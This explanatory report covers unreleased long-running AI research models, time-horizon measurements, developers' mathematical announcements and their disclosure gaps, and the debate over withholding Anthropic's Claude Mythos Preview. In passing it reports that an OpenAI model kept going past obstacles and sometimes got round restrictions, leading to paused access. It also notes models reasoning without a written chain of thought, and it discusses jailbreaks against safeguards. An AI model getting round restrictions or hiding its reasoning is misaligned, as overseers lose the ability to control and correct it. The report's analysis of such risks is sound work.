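# Unreleased long-running AI research models: why developers withhold them and what outsiders can learn about them

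## What a long-running research model is and what it means to withhold one

A long-running model, also called a long-horizon model, is a language model trained to pursue one task autonomously for hours, days or weeks. Companies use these models for research, including AI research, and keep some in-house. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one, a general-purpose model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI's staff also used the model for other work until the company temporarily paused access because of unwanted behaviour.

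An unreleased model is one that neither the public nor ordinary customers can use, whether or not it has been announced. Both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have had such models. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic had three internal models in autumn 2026 that were better than anything the public had seen. It draws on an investigation by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

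### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions specified in that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes such a program for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web search. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the program runs it, adds the result to the end of the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

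One request from a user can set off hundreds of these calls. Each call adds to the text, and a model can read only a fixed amount at once (its context window). When the text gets too long, the program replaces it with a shorter substitute and continues, so a run can go on even after its full record would no longer fit in the context window. A run often produces a set of changed files, with a final message that is little more than a note that the work is done.

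The model also writes out text while working towards an answer. The unedited text is its raw reasoning, or chain of thought, and is the nearest thing to a record of why an agent took a given step. Codex users cannot read it because, as Bolin shows, OpenAI's servers return a summary and an encrypted version that only those servers can decode. Even the full text would be an incomplete record, since *GPT-6 Astra*, an OpenAI model from September 2026, can do some work without writing any reasoning down. When it works this way, it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human probably 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*.

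### Training on long tasks

In reinforcement learning a model tries tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards the behaviour that earns reward. Developers used the method on chatbots before they used it on agents, and Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write the two cases side by side. For a chatbot, an episode is one prompt and one reply. A scoring model built from human preferences, or a rule that checks the answer, gives the reply *a* a single number *r*(*a*), and training pushes up the average of that number:

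J = E[ r(a) ]

An agent's episode has many steps. At step *t* the world is in a state *s*ₜ, of which the model sees only a part, such as the output of its last command. The model takes an action *a*ₜ, which may be text or a tool call, and the state changes, sometimes unpredictably. Training now pushes up the average of a sum over the whole run:

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here *R* is the reward at each step, which may be zero until the task is finished, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives after 500 steps counts for under 1% of its original value. If it is the only reward, it is also the only signal for judging all 500 steps, both good and bad.

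Long tasks are also awkward to train on for practical reasons. *AgentRL* (2025), which presents a system for this kind of training, notes that computing power is wasted when a batch of runs has to advance in step, and that models tend to explore less as training goes on, although tasks with many steps call for more exploration. Training also requires a way to tell whether the task succeeded. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. When METR had models design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A model that can work on a proof for a week may therefore still be poor at choosing which problems are worth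 that much time.

### Three meanings of "long-running"

The words "long-running" and "persistent" are used for three different properties: how long a task a model can finish, how long it runs unattended, and its tendency to keep trying after a failure. A model can have any one of these without much of the others.

The time horizon is a widely used measure of task length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the agent's chance of success on the curve is 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean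 that the agent works for 12 hours. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a developer cannot lengthen the horizon by stringing tasks together.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives figures from a May 2026 METR report. The best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an error range of 5 to 61 hours, and the companies' internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. At 80% success, the horizons were about an hour and a half for public models and 3 to 4 hours for internal ones. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, where the internal models seemed to be. It has since added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer evidence on public models.

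Time horizons need careful interpretation even when their error bars are narrow. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty climbs steadily for longer tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons also vary with the kind of work, and METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software.

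Data on real work inside AI companies give even shorter task lengths. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares data that Google and OpenAI have published on their own staff's use of AI. Models reached 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward. He finds benchmark-based estimates more than 30 times too long. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers are new to the tasks, which a specialist might do up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real tasks.

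The time a model runs unattended is clock time. Rodriguez recalls that in late 2025 Anthropic said Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours, building a workplace chat app. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of about the same date, at 4 hours 49 minutes. These figures would seem contradictory if both were read as "how long Claude can work."

Persistence here means a model's tendency to keep trying after a failed attempt or an obstacle, not memory kept between sessions. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that training on long tasks builds it. The researchers compared a small open model before and after such training by putting both versions in identical situations and scoring their next action. In ordinary situations the trained version was no better,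 choosing the superior action in 46.8% of cases on a coding task and 42.8% on a grid-navigation game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the decision, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Starting from the mistake, the trained version finished the coding task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the untrained version. Most of its overall advantage disappeared when only a few turns were allowed.

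That experiment used a model of about four billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of the big companies, and recovering from a mistake is milder than refusing to give up. Still, the link is easy to see, because a run that stops early earns nothing if reward comes only when the task is finished.

OpenAI's July post uses two of these meanings. It uses "long-running" and "long-horizon" to mean time unattended, with actions that unfold "over hours, days, or even weeks". It uses "persistence" to mean repeated attempts. Earlier models stopped at an obstacle and returned to the user, whereas this one often kept going and sometimes got round restrictions. The post gives no task length in METR's sense, and its "long horizon" is a different quantity from METR's "time horizon".

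### The stages of access

A model can become available to more and more people in six stages.

1. Training. The model is still being made, and only the staff who build and test it run it.
2. Internal use. The developer's own staff and systems use the model for real work. The literature also says "internal deployment", which Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it.
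3. Testing by an outside evaluator. An independent organisation tests the model or reviews the developer's evidence about it.
4. Limited access. Selected outside organisations can use the model for their own purposes.
5. Public release as a paid service. Anyone who pays can send the model requests, but it stays on computers that the developer controls.
6. Published weights. The developer posts the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with enough hardware can run a copy.

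The order runs from narrowest to widest access, and companies do not always follow it chronologically. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, points out that staff may use a model before anyone has assessed it thoroughly, and that some models may only ever be used inside the company. Outside testing does not necessarily inform the public either. METR evaluates some nonpublic models but publishes its time horizon estimates only once a model is public. Terms also vary. Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* uses "closed development" to cover both internal evaluation and restricted outside testing. When OpenAI wrote in July about restoring limited access, it meant access for its own staff, which is still internal use.

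The last step, releasing the weights, is the hardest to undo. A company can switch off a paid service, but Partnership on AI notes that once a developer releases weights, it effectively cannot shut down the systems others build on them.

### What a developer can withhold

Withholding a model can mean not letting outsiders use it, not releasing its weights, or not disclosing facts about its abilities or training.

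The public usually learns about a model's abilities from a system card, the developer's published report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Companies revise these cards after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and six days later added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. In this report, "training disclosure" means facts about the data, computing power, methods and reward signals used to train a model. Partnership on AI recommends publishing a "key ingredient list" that covers much of this.

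The four can occur separately. Suppose a company called Quillmoor has trained a model that works on new battery materials for a week at a time.

- Quillmoor could withhold only the use. It publishes its test results and its training methods and gives a university a copy of the weights to study, under a contract that forbids anyone to put the model to work.
- It could withhold only the weights, by selling the model as a service and publishing everything it knows about the model's abilities and training.
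- It could withhold only facts about abilities. Customers can use the model and download it, and they know how Quillmoor trained it, but the company sits on a test in which the model turned out to be good at designing explosives.
- Or it could withhold only facts about training: the service, the weights and the test results are all public, and the data and rewards are secret.

In the first case, Quillmoor could withhold the use because the university was bound by a contract. If Quillmoor had posted the weights publicly, anyone with the hardware could have run the model.

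A developer can also share information with an outside evaluator that it withholds from the public. For 11 weeks, Anthropic gave METR access to internal test scores, data on training and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year before, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic then redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, Rodriguez reports. The public learned that the models existed and roughly how much they had sped up the work, but didn't see most of the evidence.

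### Four views on withholding

Some people defend holding a model back until it is safe to release. They argue that tests before release miss problems, so a company should first watch the model in limited internal use, where the company can still pause the work and repair the safeguards. OpenAI presents its own pause as an example.

Others defend secrecy on commercial grounds. A model that does research gives its developer a lead, and its long runs use computing power that could serve paying customers. Publishing its training method would help rivals build their own.

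Apollo Research considers internal use risky. Staff may run a model with weaker safeguards and broader permissions than customers would get, and may use it to help develop its successor, without anyone outside the company knowing it exists. Withholding the model from the public doesn't reduce these risks and can hide them.

Some argue that research needs models outsiders can examine. If only the developer can run a model, outsiders cannot repeat its results or study its failures. They have to rely on the company's account, or on that of the few evaluators it lets in.

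## What developers publish about these models and their training

Much of the public record on unreleased models consists of mathematical announcements, and outsiders can check a proof without running the model that found it. OpenAI made four such announcements between May and October 2026. Anthropic made one in August, and one of its mathematicians announced another result on his own website in November. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step and so settle whether the proof is right. Outsiders have only what the developer publishes about how it trained the model, what the proof cost and how many other problems the model failed to solve.

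### OpenAI's four announcements

The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can be exactly 1 apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that this number grows barely faster than *n* and is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) published a disproof. For some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many *n*, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, and the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

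OpenAI did not name the model but described it as a new general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no added machinery for searching through proof strategies. Staff had tried it on "a collection of Erdős problems", but the company did not say how many. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, and OpenAI released an abridged version of the model's chain of thought. It also plotted how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing power. Staff made those runs after they had verified the proof, so the plot does not show how much computing power the original discovery took.

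On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited ten results to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". No one had made progress on the main question of any of these problems for at least ten years. The tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) used to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total at OpenAI's prices for Sol, another of its models. People then turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote the Lean versions. Quartz (2026) reported that the manuscript ran to 249 pages and that the Lean code had no gaps. OpenAI also released a narration of the thinking behind each solution, written by a model.

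The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the failures were missing. According to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had tried other major problems without success. Willison (2026) also misread the $2,000 as the price per problem, which makes the work look ten times as expensive.

The September announcement gives much more detail about how the work went. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's model proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives 28 August as the start of the model's training and describes the model as significantly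 more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

On 1 September OpenAI's staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Staff set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, settled a related question about fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents to the Navier–Stokes problem and gave them that solution to build on. They replaced the model with a further-trained version partway through, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group, which had around 10,000 agents, finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

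The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's post doesn't state the cost. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* puts it at millions of dollars. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on related questions with their own AI tools, alleged that OpenAI spent about $15 million on computing power and used their data and ideas. OpenAI denies their allegations, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its post that it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem, but could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

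On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, sorted into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to "an internal frontier model" that the company is working to release. The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which the public can buy. According to the repository's description, as summarised in Constantin's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (2026), OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. OpenAI told Scientific American that almost every result came from one agent given one prompt, according to the report carried in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The two results that fell outside the standard procedure were one on the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up a person edited for readability, and a proof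 of a case of the Hodge conjecture.

OpenAI also released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. Accounts conflict on whether it published the prompts. The day after the release, Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that OpenAI had published none. Three days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found prompts for the same ten results. They are probably right, since thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a line from the prompt telling the model to present a full solution even where a problem was listed as open. The October page contains nothing about how OpenAI trained the model.

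### Two results from Claude

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that "an unreleased research version of Claude" had improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. If it holds, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as mathematicians expect. Before August 2026, mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros lie on the line. According to Anthropic, the model raised that figure to 67.2%.

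Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, gave the model its instructions. He asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself while he mostly sent encouragement like "keep going". The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians checked the paper, another employee worked with Claude on the Lean version, and two outside experts read the paper at short notice. Anthropic released transcripts of the process and Claude's explanation of how it reached the result. None of the other five announcements included as full an account of a single run.

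The November result was far bigger, but much less was published about it. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that he published a four-page note and a Lean proof in 14 archive files, but left out a written version because his attempt at one had passed 250,000 pages. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the Lean check on his own computer and had seen at least three other successful checks, according to Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. Anthropic declined to comment.

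Alpöge's part was much larger than Sumner's. He had been planning for the problem since he was a student, and wrote that he steered the work to the right setting before Claude supplied the decisive step. His note includes a timeline, compiled by Claude, that runs from 6 October to 16 November. It does not give the computing power used in those six weeks, and the press accounts call the model only "Claude".

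### What the announcements disclosed

The table shows how much the company, or Alpöge in the last row, disclosed with each announcement. "Partly disclosed" covers a total without a breakdown, edited or summarised reasoning, and a model family name such as "Claude" without a version.

| Announcement | Model name | Size | Training data | Training method | Computing power in training | Computing power per result | Prompts | Reasoning released | Attempts made |
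|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (OpenAI, May) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Partly disclosed | Not disclosed | Partly disclosed | Not disclosed | Partly disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Ten results (OpenAI, August) | Partly disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Partly disclosed | Not disclosed | Partly disclosed | Not disclosed |
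| Zeta zeros (Anthropic, August) | Partly disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Partly disclosed | Partly disclosed |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI, September) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Partly disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Disclosed | Partly disclosed | Not disclosed | Partly disclosed |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, October) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Partly disclosed | Partly disclosed | Partly disclosed | Partly disclosed |
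| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, November) | Partly disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Four columns cover the model's size and its training data, method and computing power. Of their 24 cells, 22 are "not disclosed", and the other two give little detail. For the unit distance model, OpenAI said only that it had no special training in mathematics. For the Navier–Stokes model, the only remark about data is the caveat about two users' de-identified data, which appears in a passage on the rival effort. None of the announcements describes the reward signals or the tasks used in training.

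In the last four columns, which concern the run itself, only 9 of 24 cells are "not disclosed", including all four in Alpöge's row. All five company announcements include some figure for computing power per result. Developers therefore report their results and roughly how much computing power they used, but say very little about how they made the model.

In an earlier post, *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI gave a rare description of its training goals. It was working on a model meant to reason more rigorously and think for many hours, but readers still cannot tell which tasks or rewards it used to pursue that aim.

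The gap on the training side also makes the figures on the other side less useful than they look. OpenAI counted in dollars in August, in tokens in September and in hours of ChatGPT Pro in October. By a common rule of thumb, the computing power a model needs to write *T* tokens is

C ≈ 2 × N × T

where *N* is the number of parameters, or weights, in use for each token, and *C* counts arithmetic operations. Take the 31 million tokens of the zeta result. If the model used 100 billion parameters per token, the tokens took about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If it used 2 trillion, they took about 1.2 × 10²⁰, twenty times as many. Anthropic disclosed *T* and withheld *N*, so an outsider can say that the Navier–Stokes proof took some 4,000 times as many tokens as the zeta result, but not how the two compare in computing power.

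The August figure of $2,000 has a similar problem. OpenAI priced Astra's tokens at Sol's rates, but a token from a bigger model costs more to produce, so the figure is a better guide to how many tokens Astra used than to what they cost to produce.

### Released models

Developers are not very open about how they train the models they sell, either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades companies on 100 indicators. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to about 40, from 58 a year earlier. Training data and the computing power used for training were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A company can evidently disclose far more than most do and stay in business, though IBM is not competing to build the most capable model.

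In the same week of August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, and GPT-5, a paid service. The gpt-oss model card gives the number of parameters, which anyone with the weights could count anyway, and lists about 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for training the larger model. Users of gpt-oss can also read the full chain of thought. The GPT-5 system card gives no figure for size or for the computing power used in training. The two cards are about equally vague about training data. The gpt-oss card describes trillions of tokens of text with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge, and the GPT-5 card lists the public internet, material from partners, and material from users and human trainers.

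Selling a model as a service therefore does not, by itself, lead developers to disclose much about its training. If OpenAI released its October model with as much disclosure as it gave for GPT-5, the table's entries for size and training compute would not change, and the entry for data would change to "partly" because of a sentence or two.

When a developer releases a model, customers get a named model and a system card, and can put their own questions to the model. None of the five company announcements mentions a system card for the model it describes. But a developer can publish one for a model it is withholding, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview.

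### Which announcements concern the same model

Some of the announcements are easy to connect. In its July post on long-horizon models, OpenAI says the model it describes is the one behind the unit distance result. OpenAI calls the Navier–Stokes model significantly more capable than the GPT-6 Astra that customers use, so those two are different models. The October page mentions an "internal frontier model" and links that phrase to the Navier–Stokes announcement. Constantin treats this model and the Navier–Stokes model as the same, while thezvi writes that they are "presumably" the same.

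Even if they are right, "the same model" is a loose description of something still in training. OpenAI replaced its agents' model with a newer version during the 88-hour run in September and wrote that performance was still improving. Later that month, according to Business Standard, it said an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems after less than a month of training. By October the model may have had several more weeks of training, and the 372 families could come from more than one version. OpenAI has not said whether training began from scratch on 28 August or continued from an existing model such as Astra. The ability to solve a Millennium problem after eight days of training would be astonishing in a new model, but much weaker evidence of fast progress if those eight days were further training on an already strong one.

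It is less clear how the May and August models are related. In its August post, OpenAI credits the earlier unit distance result to "an unreleased model" and the ten new results to Astra, but doesn't say whether the unreleased model was an early form of Astra. Customers also can't tell how close "an internal version of Astra" is to the product they received in September, although Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited the product with results in the same fields. Another unnamed model was involved in a security incident during OpenAI's testing in July. Gizmodo asked the company how that model was related to Astra and got no reply.

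For Anthropic, the August announcement describes the model as an unreleased research version of Claude, but it is unclear from the November announcement whether the model had been released. Alpöge could therefore have used a public model or any of the three internal models that Rodriguez reported.

Knowing which model is which matters for safety because a report on one model's behaviour is evidence about another only if the two are closely related. The public record does not show whether the October model descends from the unit distance model, so readers cannot infer from OpenAI's July description of unwanted persistence whether the October model shares it.

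They matter for judging ability too. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* points out that a mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could buy, to reproduce the unit distance disproof. The essay argues that OpenAI's success may owe more to searching through many Erdős problems than to a better model. Only a comparison with earlier models, it says, could distinguish the two explanations. This is a good objection, though reproducing a result is easier than finding it, since the person asking already knows that the conjecture is false. A similar doubt applies to the October results, because one user whom thezvi quotes wrote that agents running on released models had already solved some of the same problems. OpenAI has not said how many of the 372 its public models could have solved.

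### Why 372 out of 4,000 is not a success rate

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published 372 families of results. The ratio of these numbers, 9.3%, is not the model's chance of solving an open problem, for several reasons.

The 4,000 figure counts problems, while the 372 figure counts families of manuscripts. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can include a main result along with companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, which is why the 372 families contain 722 manuscripts. One family might settle two of the 4,000 problems.

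A family also need not contain a full solution. By the count in Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The share changes a good deal with the standard of success:

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published family | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
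| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last row is too strict a measure of correctness, because a proof can be sound without Lean code. The first row overstates how many problems were solved.

OpenAI also published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The model may have solved other problems that the company thought too minor to write up, though OpenAI hasn't said how many. If so, 9.3% is too low.

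Then there is the number of tries. OpenAI's statement that most results came from one prompt to one agent does not say how often it ran that prompt on each problem. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If all the problems were equally hard and OpenAI made four tries at each, solving 9.3% of them would mean a success rate of about 2.4% per try, compared with 9.3% if it made one try at each. Sutherland, whom Dent cites, objected that outsiders cannot verify the single-prompt claim.

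Some problems are harder than others, so any success rate depends on the list. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported a 45% rate in an earlier announcement, but the lower rate since then is not evidence that the model got worse. The October release also included claimed proofs of 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models ranked as most important. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate. If the ranking is roughly right, the model did at least as well on famous problems as on the rest. But the 4,000 problems might leave out many of the 500, and nobody outside OpenAI can check without the full list.

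Leaving out the failures also affects estimates of what the model costs to use. At three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking each, the 372 published families of results come to 1,116 hours. If every one of the 4,000 problems took three hours, solved or not, the total is 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each published family. The failures may have taken longer than the successes, since a run that finds a proof can stop. OpenAI has published only the smaller number, but a university department estimating the cost of using such a model would want the larger one.

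A real success rate requires a list of problems fixed in advance, a rule for what counts as solved, the number of tries, and the result for every problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a set of open problems partly for this purpose. Its *About FrontierMath* says the set can supply "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics. OpenAI could use its own 4,000 problems as a denominator if it published the ones its model failed on. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that it had not done so.

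## The case for holding a model back until it is safe to release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model up to then, and declined to release it to the public, largely because it was so good at breaking into computers. The case for doing so is an argument from misuse, with four premises:

- The model can do serious harm in some people's hands.
- Safeguards for public use are not yet good enough to prevent that harm.
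- A release is hard to undo.
- Limited access yields much of the benefit in the meantime.

If all four are true, waiting does little harm and releasing early could be disastrous. The argument supports only a delay, because better safeguards would remove the reason to wait. It also covers only what users might do with a model, not the harm a model could cause in internal use.

### How much harm the model could do

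Developers have overestimated this kind of harm before. In 2019 OpenAI at first released only a weaker version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use the larger versions to mass-produce misinformation. It released those in stages over the following months. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls the fear overblown. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi agrees that GPT-2 was harmless, but thinks the worry was reasonable at the time because OpenAI did not know how text on demand would affect the world.

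Anthropic had much more evidence. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the company report that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also write exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Engineers with no security training asked it for one in the evening and had it the next morning. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in part of the Firefox browser into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, a success rate that Understanding AI puts at 72%.

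The Firefox result is less alarming than it looks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the test left out some of the browser's defences, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had since fixed. In outside tests, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours, but it failed on a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off test computer). The UK government's AI Security Institute concluded that the model outperformed its predecessors but could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The danger was therefore clearest for the many organisations with weak defences.

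Outsiders could not check most of the flaws in April, because over 99% were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from documents. Nobody can recover a document from its hash, but changing even one word of the document changes the hash. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish its report, and anyone can confirm that the report matches the April hash and so already existed then. Readers have to wait for publication to judge how serious the flaw was. Meanwhile, contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

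Even if a model is dangerous, withholding it may not prevent harm for long. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning rather than training specifically for hacking, and every leading developer is pursuing those improvements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If a rival does so after six months, a nine-month delay prevents at most six months of harm.

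Supporters of the delay can reply that even a few months matter a great deal. Carlini and colleagues expect models like this to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, once developers routinely use them to fix code before shipping it, but think attackers could gain in the short term. In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). On this view, the value of a delay depends on how much software people fix during it.

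### When safeguards are good enough

In April, Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to release other models of the same class eventually, but first had to develop safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. On 2 June, it wrote that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

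A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the version for selected partners. When a Fable user makes a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the service automatically passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic accepted that this would also divert some legitimate scientific and security work.

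Testers had been attacking the safeguards for weeks, which partly explains how they could be missing on 2 June and ready on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US and UK governments and private organisations spent thousands of hours testing them before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests.

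But Anthropic described its standard differently after the launch. On 2 June it wrote of "highly robust safeguards" that would prevent misuse. By 12 June it wrote that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any developer, and that it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive and to catch successful ones through monitoring. Either the tests went better than the company expected, or it accepted a lower standard than the one it had set on 2 June.

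"Until it is safe" is a vague condition, and developers usually decide for themselves when they have met it. The condition can still be useful. A demand for perfect safety would keep every capable model off the market permanently, so any usable standard has to accept some risk. Developers could at least agree on how to measure that risk. In July, Anthropic (2026) proposed a shared standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is.

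OpenAI made a similar compromise in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that it would release the model broadly but limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. If a developer can separate a dangerous ability from the rest of a model, the argument from misuse justifies withholding only that ability. Withholding the whole model makes sense when the separation is unreliable, as Anthropic thought it was in April.

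### Whether a release can be undone

A developer can shut off a paid service after release, which it can't do with published weights. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer. It restored global access about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the order (Fortune, 2026).

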